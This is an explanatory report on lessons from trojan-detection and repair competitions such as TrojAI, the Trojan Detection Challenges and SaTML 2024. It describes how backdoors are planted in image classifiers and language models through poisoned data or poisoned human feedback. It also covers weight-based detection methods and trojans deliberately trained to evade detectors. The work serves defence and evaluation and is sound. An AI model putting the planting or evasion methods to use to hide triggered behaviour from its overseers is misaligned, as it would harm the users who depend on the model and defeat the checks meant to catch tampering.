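# Lessons from trojan detection competitions for judging neural network repair methods

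## Trojans, detectors, repairs and the competitions that scored them

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The network works as its buyer expects on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the trojan. BadNets, a 2017 paper, gave one of the first demonstrations, in which an image classifier misread a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark. Since then, several organisations have run public competitions for programs that detect trojans and, more recently, for programs that remove them. One of these is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

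### How a trojan gets into a network

Suppose a carmaker buys a traffic-sign classifier from a contractor, and someone at the contractor wants to be able to make it misread stop signs. This attacker takes a few hundred training photographs of stop signs, pastes a small yellow square onto each sign, and changes the photographs' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". The attacker then mixes them with tens of thousands of unaltered photographs and trains the network in the usual way. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels, including the false ones. Only the square distinguishes the altered photographs from the other photographs of stop signs, so the network comes to depend on it.

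The early TrojAI rounds used nearly this set-up. The organisers combined traffic signs with street backgrounds and used coloured polygons as triggers, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). They often put the polygon on other kinds of sign too, and left those labels correct. Without that step, a network can learn the cruder rule that the polygon means "speed limit", whatever sign it is on. Some TrojAI trojans did follow this rule, and the programme called their triggers global. Others fired only if the polygon was in a certain place or had a certain colour, and some used a tint over the whole picture as the trigger.

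A yellow square is a useful trigger for an attacker because real stop signs seldom have one. According to IARPA's public *TrojAI* page, a trigger must be rare for the attack to work, since a common one would cause failures in normal use and make users suspicious. The trigger need not be artificial. IARPA gives the example of a classifier that sorts people into soldiers and civilians but has learned to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

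Language models can carry trojans too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares such a trojan to a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase appears. Attackers can poison human feedback instead of photographs. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used an attack in which a malicious annotator adds a secret string to harmful requests and marks compliance as the better answer. The trained model refuses such requests unless they contain the string.

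To plant a trojan, an attacker chooses not only the trigger but also how many examples to poison, whether to train a network from scratch or fine-tune an existing one (train it a little further), and which of the resulting networks to keep. The insertion procedure includes all of these choices and the rules for selecting networks. Selection is a substantial part of the procedure. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 networks in the TrojAI datasets and another 28,235 left over, which either missed the accuracy required for release or were surplus to the round.

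### Measuring the attack and the detector

A trojaned network's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted. If the carmaker knew about the yellow square, pasted it onto 200 new photographs of stop signs and got "speed limit" for 190 of them, the ASR would be 95%. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. If it classifies 970 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 97%. A successful attack keeps both numbers high. In practice, the carmaker can measure only clean accuracy, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

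Detectors need another measure because they take a whole network as input and output a score for how likely it is to contain a trojan. The usual choice is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector scores two trojaned networks 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean networks 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean network, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% on average.

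AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all four by ten would leave it at 75%. Even with a good AUROC, the carmaker still has to choose a cutoff for rejecting networks. With a cutoff of 0.5, this detector would pass one trojaned network and reject one clean one. TrojAI at first ranked entries by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong probabilities very heavily. According to Reese and colleagues, teams then spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, for instance by clipping them away from 0 and 1, and the organisers eventually made AUROC the main measure.

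### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Dealing with a trojan involves at least three jobs. Detection means determining whether the network contains a trojan. Diagnosis means finding out what the trigger is, what it makes the network do and, if possible, which part of the network produces that behaviour. For the sign classifier, a full diagnosis would establish that a yellow square on a stop sign produces the output "speed limit" and identify the weights responsible. Repair means changing the network so that it classifies a stop sign with a square as "stop" again, while keeping everything else it could do intact.

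Success at one of these jobs does not imply success at another. A detector can classify a network correctly without giving any clue to the trigger. Repair is also possible without a diagnosis. The carmaker could attempt a blind repair by retraining the classifier on clean photographs in the hope of removing any trojan. A diagnosed repair instead targets a flaw that someone has first located or described. Repair is useful because throwing away a large and expensive model is often not an option. But Reese and colleagues point out that repairing a clean network reduces its accuracy for no benefit, and repairing a trojaned one may only make the trojan fire less often.

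*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with separate tracks for detection and diagnosis. In the two diagnosis tracks, entrants knew that every network was trojaned. In one they predicted the output that the trigger produces, and in the other they marked the trigger's position and shape, which the organisers scored by how much the predicted area overlapped the true one. NYU's *Competition Eligibility* (2020) instead describes a student contest in which assessors weigh clean accuracy, ASR, trigger recovery and trojan detection together.

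### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis looks for trojans in a network's weights without running the network on any input. A program reduces each layer to summary figures, such as the mean, the largest value or the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. It does this for many networks already known to be trojaned or clean, then trains an ordinary classifier on the figures to tell the two apart. One explanation in the TrojAI report for why a trojan would affect these figures concerns the final layer, which has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a yellow square on any sign must lead to "speed limit", the row for "speed limit" has to accept a far wider range of inputs than the other rows, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large total. The check is quick once the classifier is trained, but it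 produces only a probability and gives the carmaker no trigger to examine.

Trigger inversion uses the network's behaviour to reconstruct a suspected trigger. The program adds a candidate patch to clean photographs and calculates which small change to the patch would push the network's answer furthest towards, say, "speed limit". It makes that change and repeats the process many times, usually with a penalty on large patches. Making a clean network classify every stop sign as a speed-limit sign should take a large patch. If a tiny patch is enough for one answer and for no other, that answer is probably the attacker's target. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that the 2022 challenge used as a baseline, runs this search for each class and looks for one whose patch is unusually small. The search also helps with diagnosis because it produces a picture of the suspected trigger. However, it needs far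 more computing than weight analysis, and it can mislead because small patches can sometimes fool an untampered network. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The search is harder with text, because a program cannot change a word by a small amount as it can a pixel.

### How organisers build a contest

Organisers cannot collect many trojans from the wild, so they make their own. They train a large set of networks, about half of them with trojans in the case of TrojAI, and split the set. Reese and colleagues describe three parts. The training set is public, with labels that say which networks are trojaned, and teams use it to build their detectors. The sequestered test set stays on machines at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. Teams send in their detectors as sealed software packages, which run there with no network connection.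 Since teams could submit roughly every twelve hours and see their scores, they could also tune a detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to measure how much they had done this. The first image round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training networks, 100 for testing and 100 held out. Later rounds released fewer training networks, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned, to encourage detectors that did not need a large labelled collection.

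The 2022 challenge was simpler to run. According to its rules page, *Tracks*, entrants submitted predictions rather than software, and there were 1,000 networks each for training, validation and testing. The organisers withheld the validation and test labels, allowed five submissions in total on the test set, and barred entrants from training extra networks.

A repair contest requires more of its organisers, who must keep both clean and triggered inputs and run them through the repaired network. In TrojAI's repair rounds, the submitted program received networks and returned altered ones. The main score combined the fall in ASR with the share of ordinary performance that the network kept. The 2022 IEEE Trojan Removal Competition used clean accuracy and ASR, and added poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the repaired network classifies correctly (IEEE Computer Society, 2023).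 The Anti-BAD Challenge (2025) set the same kind of problem for language models. Entrants received compromised models and test inputs and sent back outputs (Anti-BAD Challenge, *Tasks and Application Scenarios*), so the organisers could score the outputs without receiving a repaired model.

Three other contests were about finding triggers. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants language models that each contained many trojans. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) puts the number in the thousands, but the CodaLab leaderboard page (2023) puts it in the hundreds. The other two contests were part of SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. In one, Rando and colleagues planted a different secret string in each of five language models, and entrants looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would make a model give harmful answers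 to any question. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the other, in which entrants produced pictures or captions to help ordinary people recognise the triggers in an image classifier. The classifier had 12 trojans with published triggers and four with secret triggers for entrants to guess.

| Contest | Dates | What it asked for | Source |
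|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Announced February 2019; first round June 2020; final report January 2026 | Detection of trojans in networks of many kinds; repair as well from 2024 | Reese and colleagues |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | 2022 | Detection; the target answer; the trigger's place and shape; trojans that evade detectors | Mazeika and colleagues |
| IEEE Trojan Removal Competition | 2022; findings presented May 2023 | Removal of trojans with little loss of performance | IEEE Computer Society |
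| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | 2023 | Triggers of trojans in language models; in a separate track, prompts that draw out forbidden behaviour | NeurIPS |
| SaTML 2024, language models | 2024 | A string that unlocks harmful answers in each of five models | Rando and colleagues |
| SaTML 2024, image classifier | 2024 | Pictures or captions that let people identify triggers; guesses at four secret triggers | Casper and colleagues |
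| Anti-BAD Challenge | October 2025 to February 2026 | Suppression of trojans in language models, without the training data or knowledge of the trigger | Anti-BAD Challenge |

### Why detection scores bear on repair

All of these contests use planted flaws, whose triggers the organisers know. Nobody can be sure of the right diagnosis for a flaw that arose by accident, but with a planted one the organisers can tell, as Casper and colleagues put it, whether an explanation of the network's behaviour is causally correct. They can also measure ASR before and after a repair, which the carmaker could not do.

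The drawback is that each score is measured on networks made with a particular insertion procedure. Suppose the organisers of a sign-classifier contest gave every trojaned network an extra hour of training and gave the clean ones none. A detector that picked up traces of the extra hour could reach an AUROC of 100% while being useless against a trojan planted any other way. Repair scores have the same problem. If the organisers always planted the yellow square with a little fine-tuning at the very end, a little more fine-tuning on clean photographs might be enough to remove it. That treatment would earn an excellent score, but the score would not show whether it works on a trojan that had been in the network from the first day of training.

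Researchers have had much less chance to find out how often this happens in repair. Of the 27 TrojAI datasets that Reese and colleagues list, only two are for repair, and both date from 2024. By then, detection teams had been working against planted trojans for four years, so most of the evidence on how a scored method can come to fit the way trojans are planted is from detection.

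## Why high detection scores often reflected how the trojans were planted

Reese and colleagues distinguish two ways a detector can earn a misleading score. A detector over-fits if it memorises the networks in its training set and does badly on others. It over-specialises if it works on new networks, but only those from the contest round it was built for. Repair methods can have either fault, so the first thing to check about a claimed repair is whether its score depends on the flaw itself or on how the flaw was planted. The usual precaution of scoring on unseen networks catches over-fitting but does very little to reveal over-specialisation.

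### Running detectors on other rounds

TrojAI's evaluators looked for over-specialisation in rounds 2 (August 2020), 3 (December 2020) and 4 (February 2021). They ran the detectors submitted to each round on the networks from the other two. All three rounds involved image classification, because a detector for image classifiers cannot process, say, a language model. The evaluators measured cross-entropy, where lower is better. Answering 50% for every network gives about 0.69, and a team had to reach 0.345 to beat an early round.

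Most of the successful detectors did much worse on rounds other than their own. The ARM-UCSD team's round 3 entries did well on round 3 and poorly on the other two. TrinitySRITrojAI's round 3 entries did slightly worse than ARM-UCSD's on round 3 but carried over slightly better. Its round 4 entries did well only on round 4. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's entries carried over best. Its round 2 entries carried over a little to round 3 and poorly to round 4. Several of its round 3 entries also did well on round 2, but none did well on round 4. Some of its round 4 entries did well on round 2 and passably on round 3.

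Cross-entropy may exaggerate these failures, because teams tuned their detectors' probabilities to each round. On another round's networks, those probabilities could be badly off even if the detector still ranked the networks in roughly the right order. In round 11, for example, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over about 14 submissions, while its AUROC rose only from 95.9% to 96.6%. Some of the drop in performance between rounds probably happened because this tuning no longer fit, not because the detectors were worse at telling trojaned networks from clean ones.

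To check for over-fitting, the evaluators ran round 4 detectors on that round's training, test and holdout networks. After a poor first entry, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submitted three detectors that scored very well on the training networks and poorly on the test and holdout networks, as one would expect from memorising. Its next entry did worse on the training networks but better on the other two sets, and it beat the round. Other detectors also tended to do best on the training networks. But test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams had not worked out the test set's answers through repeated submissions.

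That is good news about the leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether detectors were over-specialised. In most rounds, the training, test and holdout networks all came from one procedure. In the imaginary contest where trojaned networks get an extra hour of training, those in the holdout set get it too, so a detector that responds only to the extra training will score as well on them as on the test set. A larger holdout set would only make the same misleading score more precise. A holdout score estimates a detector's average performance on networks from one insertion procedure. Measuring its performance on another procedure requires networks made with that procedure.

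### A detector with no theory of trojans

A detector can do very well in these contests without using any information about triggers. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) treat each weight as a coordinate, so that a network becomes a point in a space with millions of dimensions. They found that a flat surface can often separate the clean points from the trojaned ones.

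The method needs a set of networks that share an architecture, some labelled clean and some labelled trojaned. It first flattens each network by writing all its weights as one long list in a fixed order, so that each position in the list corresponds to the same place in every network. It leaves out blocks of weights that differ in size between networks, such as the final layer when some classifiers have more classes than others.

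The program then normalises the weights by dividing each block by its standard deviation, which puts all the blocks on a common scale. If all the networks began as copies of one public pre-trained network, the program also subtracts that network's weights, leaving only the changes made by later training. Huster and colleagues found that this subtraction made the classifier more robust, particularly in combination with normalisation, even though subtraction alone only moves the origin of the space and cannot make inseparable points separable.

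Networks trained from scratch are also hard to compare weight by weight, because the units inside a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, does not change what the network does. A unit that responds to red borders may be the 17th in one sign classifier and the 402nd in another, so comparing the weights at position 4,112 across such networks is close to meaningless. Huster and colleagues instead sort the weights in each block from smallest to largest. Position 4,112 in a block then holds its 4,112th smallest weight, which is comparable between networks, although sorting discards all information about where in the block each weight was.

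There are still far too many weights for a few hundred examples. The program therefore keeps the 25 blocks that do best at separating clean from trojaned networks in trials on held-out training networks. Within those blocks it computes an AUROC for every single weight, as if that weight were the whole detector, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 50% in either direction. Finally it fits a logistic regression to them:

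$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_{1000}x_{1000} + b)}}$$

Each $x$ is one of the selected weights, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the network has a trojan. Fitting sets the coefficients $c$ and the constant $b$. If the weight in a certain position tends to be slightly higher in trojaned sign classifiers than in clean ones, its coefficient is positive.

Huster and colleagues report these AUROC scores, with the best competing entry on the TrojAI leaderboard for comparison:

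| Networks | Starting weights | Without sorting | With sorting | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 10, object detection | Pre-trained | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| TrojAI round 11, image classification | Pre-trained | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| TrojAI round 13, object detection | Pre-trained | 52% | 53% | 93% |
| TrojAI round 14, reinforcement learning | Random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojAI round 15, question answering | Pre-trained | 97% | 81% | 99% |
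| TrojAI round 16, reinforcement learning | Random | 89% | 87% | 100% |
| 2022 Challenge, handwritten digits | Random | 54% | 87% | – |
| 2022 Challenge, photographs in 10 classes | Random | 71% | 100% | – |
| 2022 Challenge, photographs in 100 classes | Random | 100% | 100% | – |
| 2022 Challenge, traffic signs | Random | 44% | 90% | – |

The 2022 figures come from training networks that Huster and colleagues held out, so they measure performance on networks made by the same procedure as the classifier's training examples. The TrojAI figures come from the sequestered test sets and are impressive, especially because rival teams adapted their methods to each round while this method stayed the same.

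The exception was round 13, where the training and test networks differed in their distributions and triggers, and the classifier did barely better than guessing. Only one entry got above 80%, and it used a form of trigger inversion. Another weight-analysis method in the TrojAI programme, which summarised each layer by simple statistics, scored between 95% and 99% on rounds 12 and 14 to 17, but 75% on round 13. Both methods did well in most rounds that used the same procedure for the training and test networks, but much worse in round 13.

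Training a detector also takes many examples, generally about 50 networks according to Huster and colleagues. Round 9 combined three language tasks with three architectures, and each of the nine detectors had only about 23 training networks. Many did poorly. Adding networks from the released test set raised all nine to at least 60%, with an average of 77%. A carmaker with one suspect sign classifier has no such collection. It could create a collection by planting trojans in fifty classifiers of the same design, but it would have to guess how the contractor had planted the real trojan.

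### What the classifier may be picking up

None of this proves that the classifier responds to an accident of the contest. A trojan might leave a mark in the weights however it got there, and there is a decent argument that some trojans do. The earlier remark about the final layer, where the attacker's chosen answer tends to have unusually large weights, goes back to Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*. Their argument follows the training process. On each example, training changes the row of weights for answer $i$ by

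$$\Delta W_i = \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z$$

where $z$ is the list of features that reaches the final layer, $\eta$ is a small step size, $y_i$ is 1 if the label is $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability that the network currently gives to $i$. In most common architectures the features in $z$ are never negative. So a row's weights go up on examples with its own label and down on all the rest. If the attacker puts a yellow square on signs of every kind and labels them all "speed limit", the "speed limit" row goes up on the features of every kind of sign, and no other row does.

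To detect this, Fields and colleagues average each row, then divide the gap between the two largest averages by the gap between the largest and smallest. With averages of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09, the result is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, and the last row looks suspicious. They tried the test on 676 TrojAI networks, 174 of them trojaned. For polygon triggers, a cutoff of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones.

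They also checked for a simpler explanation, as every study of planted flaws should. Poisoning often adds examples to the target class, so the large row might reflect an imbalanced training set rather than a trojan. They tested this on German traffic signs, using one target class with 210 training images and another with 2,250. The target's row stood out in both cases.

Even this well-motivated signature depends on how the trojan was planted. It should appear clearly only if the trigger works on every class. If the yellow square affects only stop signs, the "speed limit" row gains the features of one extra class instead of all of them, so the signature would probably be much weaker. The signature also tended to be stronger when more of the training data was poisoned, a share that ranged from 2% to 50% in these networks. The correlation was 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for colour filters over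 the whole picture. An attacker can therefore make the trojan harder to detect with this test by poisoning less data, though Fields and colleagues point out that this is likely to weaken the attack too.

It is less clear whether another popular clue, the overall size of the weights in each layer, depends on how the trojans were planted. Huster and colleagues found that in round 11 the sizes for clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that the average size was useless for telling them apart. Yet a standard classifier given the size of every block separately labelled 64% of held-out networks correctly. The sizes therefore carry some information, but the obvious explanation, that a trojaned network needs larger weights to react strongly to a small trigger, is wrong. This evidence doesn't show whether the clue would still work if the trojans were planted differently.

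A shared starting point is a more concrete possible explanation. According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers trained networks from scratch where they could, because fine-tuning many networks from one source leaves them with similar weights and makes detection significantly easier. A detector can subtract the source's weights and look for unusual changes. Without sorting, the linear classifier scored 96% to 99% on three pre-trained TrojAI rounds, but only 54% and 44% on two of the four 2022 tasks, where the networks started from random weights. The starting point cannot be the whole explanation, since the unsorted classifier also did well on the reinforcement-learning networks in rounds 14 and 16 (small programs that learn to act by trial and error), which started from random weights too. A shared source is still realistic, because an attacker may well download a public model, plant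 a trojan and upload the result under a similar name. But if a detector scores well by subtracting the source, buyers can expect similar results only if they know what the source was.

### One choice about where the attacker's text goes

In an experiment with linear probes, TrojAI's evaluators measured how much a single choice in the insertion procedure can matter. Unlike the detectors above, which separate trojaned models from clean ones, a linear probe works inside one trojaned language model and estimates whether the current input has set off the trojan.

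The evaluators used 40 of the 209 models trained for an April 2024 round. In each one, a fixed trigger phrase made the model produce a fixed target phrase. They fed each model texts with and without the trigger, and after every layer they recorded the list of numbers the model had computed for the last token. They averaged these lists separately for inputs that did and did not produce the target phrase, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new input by how far its numbers lie along that direction. Because a probe might respond only to the trigger's final word, the evaluators repeated the test with just that word added to the clean texts.

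At the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a median AUROC of 99.3% and a mean of 93.5%. The scores fell into two groups, depending on where the organisers had trained the target phrase to appear. The mean was 99.8% when the target immediately followed the trigger and 86.5% when it could come anywhere after the trigger. The correlation between this choice and the probe's score was 0.92 with ordinary clean texts and 0.94 with the stricter ones. Learning rate, batch size, number of training passes and the lengths of the two phrases all had correlations of about 0.15 or less in magnitude.

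The target's timing plausibly explains the difference, although the experiment did not test this. If the target must come immediately after the trigger, the model's state at the end of the trigger has to determine the target's first word. That state can be much closer to an ordinary one if the target can come forty words later.

Target placement explains most of the correlation between attack success rate and detection score. The correlation was about 0.8 overall, but 0.48 among trojans with immediate targets and −0.20 among those with delayed ones. The median of 99.3% therefore reflects a particular mixture of trojans. If the organisers had trained every target to appear at a random distance, the same probes on the same kind of model would have had mediocre scores.

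Trojans in this round had another feature that gave them away. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Insertion trained the model on these three words together so often that, given "mercury", it would produce the other two. Reese and colleagues say that this made the trojans very easy to detect, and that the organisers responded by moving to subtler behaviour. In the later design, a fixed word or phrase still served as the trigger, but it made the model answer the question properly and then shift into an advertisement for a made-up product.

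### Trojans too weak for the contest

Organisers also shape a contest by deciding which networks to leave out. In the April 2024 round, a trojaned model qualified only if every trigger in it had an attack success rate above 95%. That threshold is reasonable for testing detectors on working trojans, but a real attacker may accept a much lower rate, for instance if many people use the model and the trigger will have many chances to work.

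Among the rejected models, the evaluators found 12 that still performed well on ordinary inputs but whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. They ran each team's best detector on these models. Four of the detectors had scored 100% on the official test set, but their scores on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, but ranking one trojaned model below every clean one lowers a detector's AUROC by only about 8 percentage points, so one or two unlucky cases could not explain a fall from 100% to around 50%.

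Detection scores fell much less in an earlier round, on question answering. Its organisers had measured the strength of each trojan on a scale from 0 to 1 and rejected those below 0.75. The evaluators ran every submission made up to March 2024 on rejected trojans, mostly with strengths between 0.1 and 0.4, and the median fall in AUROC was less than 5 percentage points. Reese and colleagues conclude that these detectors had not over-fitted to strong trojans, which seems right. Weak trojans therefore do not always defeat detectors, but the two rounds differ in too many ways to say why only one set of detectors coped. A perfect score on trojans that passed a 95% filter does not show how well a detector would do on trojans below the filter, so it has to be tested on those too.

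### Sensitivity to training settings

Target placement and trojan strength are two of dozens of settings. In another part of the TrojAI evaluation, the evaluators tried to find out which of the others mattered. For each good detector, they fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to predict from a network's recorded settings whether the detector would classify that network correctly. They then calculated how much each setting contributed to the prediction.

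In most rounds, the architecture and the training images or texts had little effect on detection accuracy, and details of training often mattered more. In round 10, the selected detectors were right about 94% of the time on networks trained for fewer than four passes through the data, and about 75% of the time on the rest. In round 11, accuracy on trojaned networks fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a colour filter.

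These are only associations, and they are fragile. Detectors had more trouble with less accurate networks in round 4, but with more accurate ones in round 11. The evaluators estimate that the settings of round 4 allowed about 900 million combinations, and they had only about 300 networks to examine.

In a separate analysis of rounds 4 and 6, the best detector's scores appeared to be linked to the amount of adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs altered to fool it. The organisers had used adversarial training to help the networks train, and did not intend it to have any connection with the trojans. The effect in round 4 looked small, but it shows how an incidental part of the training process can affect a detection score without anyone noticing.

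The evaluators also varied the detectors' own settings. One detector had an AUROC of 98.7% and six adjustable training settings. The evaluators varied one setting at a time, trying 128 values within the range that the detector's makers recommended. For each value, they retrained the detector and ran it on 119 networks. Varying one stable setting led to wrong answers in only about 1% of the runs, but the figure was about 10% for the learning rate and about 21% for the number of features the detector could consider. The wrong answers were scattered across much of the range of these two settings, so there was no obvious region to avoid. For a second detector, with an AUROC of 99.2%, the evaluators found no stable setting.

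A leaderboard score therefore measures a detector with the settings its makers chose for that round. They had labelled networks from the round to help them choose, so the settings could be over-specialised to it. Someone who faces a different insertion procedure must either keep the old settings, which may not work, or find new ones without labelled examples. Looking back over the programme, Reese and colleagues say that much of the teams' effort in each round went into this tuning, and that it limited how well the early detectors generalised.

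### Whether detectors became more general

The best counterargument is that some teams improved. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's detectors worked on a wider range of networks with each of the three image rounds, which Reese and colleagues rightly count as a success for the programme. But by round 4, teams already had the labelled training networks from rounds 2 and 3, so a round 4 detector that also does well on round 2 may have fitted several recipes at once. Running a detector on a later round that its makers had not seen is a harder test, and none of the same team's earlier detectors did well on round 4. Covering three recipes is better than covering one, but an attacker can still use a recipe that the detector wasn't trained on.

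Huster and colleagues offer stronger evidence of generality. They trained 400 small networks from scratch to classify pictures of clothing, and planted trojans with either a checkerboard or a faint watermark as the trigger. They fitted their classifier to clean networks and networks with one trigger, then tested it on other clean networks and networks with the other trigger. The AUROC was between 83% and 100% with sorting, and between 45% and 63% without it. So the classifier had found something that the two kinds of trojan had in common. This shared feature could still be a product of the shared recipe, because only the trigger had changed. The pictures and the two architectures were the same throughout, and every trojan had an ASR of 100%. The method failed in round 13, where more than the triggers changed.

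Repair methods can be tested the same way. Some learn from a collection of trojaned networks, so they run the same risk as a detector. Others have only a few settings, such as how long to retrain and at what learning rate, but these can also become fitted to a contest if the makers choose them based on its scores. A judge should ask the makers to finalize the method and all its settings, and then run it on flaws that someone else has planted differently, with another type of trigger, less poisoned data, a lower ASR or a different starting network. Changing these one at a time, as the probe experiment in effect did with the position of the target, makes it easier to tell which change a repair could not handle.

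## What happened when trojans were built to evade detectors

In most of the contests described so far, organisers planted trojans without trying to hide them from any particular detector. A contractor who sabotages a sign classifier would have good reason to hide the trojan. Attackers can run published detectors too, so the contractor could test the classifier before delivery and retrain it until the detectors found nothing. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge examined this situation in steps. The organisers made trojans harder to detect than usual, entrants made still harder ones, and other entrants then tried to detect this new kind.

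### Trojans trained to look clean

To make their evasive trojans, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned trained clean networks, with penalties that kept the results similar to clean networks in general. They also trained each network to respond only to its exact trigger, a property they call specificity. A sign classifier with an ordinary trojan may react to an orange square as well as a yellow one, so a detector that tries many patches has a good chance of setting it off. Such a detector is much less likely to set off a more specific trojan. The organisers describe the method in a companion paper, *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023), and used it to make the trojaned networks in the detection track.

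Known detectors did badly on these networks. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method described earlier, had an AUROC of 73.7%, and ABS, which also searches for triggers, had 62.9%. MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) had 63.4%. It trains a classifier on many networks known to be trojaned or clean, to tell the two apart by their outputs on chosen inputs. Some of the weakness may be due to the organisers' software. In the contest forum post *Primary Round Concluded*, Mantas Mazeika (mmazeika, 2022) explained that the organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS, and had not yet asked the original authors to check their versions.

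The best entrants did far better, with Exness scoring 99.98%, QCRI 99.96% and HRI 99.5%. On three of the four image datasets, Exness got strong results using simple summary statistics of the networks' weights. But the same procedure was used to insert trojans in the training and test networks, so the teams' methods could have been fitted to that particular procedure.

One episode suggests how easily this can happen. In July 2022, an entrant found a loophole in the detection track's validation networks. The organisers responded with a new rule, which mmazeika (2022) announced on the forum in *Addition to the competition rules*. It banned features such as the count, stored in some networks, of training batches processed. Fine-tuning can raise that count whether or not it plants a trojan. The rule still allowed any feature computed from the trained weights, although extra training might leave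 traces there too.

### The evasion track and its scoring error

In the evasion track, each team submitted 200 trojaned networks that classified handwritten digits. The organisers specified a trigger and a target answer for each network, and rejected any set with an average ASR below 97%. They then ran three detectors, MNTD and two simple scores based on accuracy and specificity, on the submitted networks and a held-out set of clean ones. A team's result was the highest of the three AUROCs, so a lower result meant better evasion.

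The organisers trained MNTD on some of a team's own trojaned networks and tested it on the others, rotating through the whole set. This gave MNTD an unusual advantage, because a buyer would seldom have labelled examples of the trojans they were looking for.

Ordinary trojans scored 94.1% under this system, so at least one detector detected them very well. The organisers' evasive trojans scored 73.9%, and those of the three best teams scored 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%. With 200 networks of each kind, chance typically moves an AUROC by about 3 percentage points either way, so the three teams' results are hard to tell from guessing or from one another.

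However, the organisers' formula scored an AUROC of 10% as better evasion than 50%, which gave teams a reason to push AUROC below 50%. This was a flaw because an AUROC far below 50% means that the detector's ranking is informative but reversed, with most clean networks above most trojaned ones. Anyone who flipped a ranking with an AUROC of 10% would get 90%.

The specificity detector, for example, puts random triggers on images and flags a network if they keep producing the same answer. A team could push its AUROC far below 50% by making trojaned networks ignore random triggers even more reliably than clean networks do. That would fool the detector as written, but the unusual reliability would be a sign of tampering. For a fixed detector, a better score would be the larger of the AUROC and 100% minus the AUROC.

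Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the error and report that, even after allowing for it, the winning trojans were more evasive than the organisers' own. The error also matters much less for MNTD, because a detector trained on a team's networks can learn the direction of the difference. The winning entries reduced MNTD's performance to chance. As far as Mazeika and colleagues know, nobody had done this before to a version of MNTD trained on the trojans it had to detect.

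### The final round

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them with trojans planted using the method of NJUST, one of the successful evasion teams. The known detectors were now close to useless, with AUROCs of 49.0% for ABS, 49.8% for MNTD and 60.3% for Neural Cleanse. However, two entries, Di Tang and IUB, scored 100%, and Exness scored 99.7%. IUB's detector was a deep-learning model of a kind normally used for time series, and it took the network's weights directly as input.

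| Networks | Known detectors | Top three entries |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion track: ordinary trojans | 94.1% (highest of three) | – |
| Evasion track: organisers' evasive trojans | 73.9% (highest of three) | – |
| Evasion track: best three teams' trojans | 49.3% to 54.2% (highest of three) | – |
| Detection track: organisers' evasive trojans | 62.9% to 73.7% | 99.5% to 99.98% |
| Final round: trojans made with NJUST's method | 49.0% to 60.3% | 99.7% to 100% |

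The organisers had planned to use the winning evasion entry. NJUST is second in the published results, behind Di Tang, so no detection team faced the trojans with the lowest score. The two scores differed by only 3.3 percentage points, though, and the scoring error makes their order even less certain.

### What the final-round entrants had to work with

Entrants had no labelled networks made with NJUST's method. According to *Tracks*, the final round had no training data, and the organisers expected teams to use their existing methods "without modification". When the networks came out on 1 November, mmazeika (2022) explained in *Final Round Dataset* that the organisers wanted to test existing detectors and see how much a change in the networks would affect them. Teams had until Friday, 4 November, to submit. The roughly 250 labelled digit classifiers available to them contained only the organisers'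 trojans. The 100% is therefore much better evidence than another perfect score on networks from a familiar procedure would have been.

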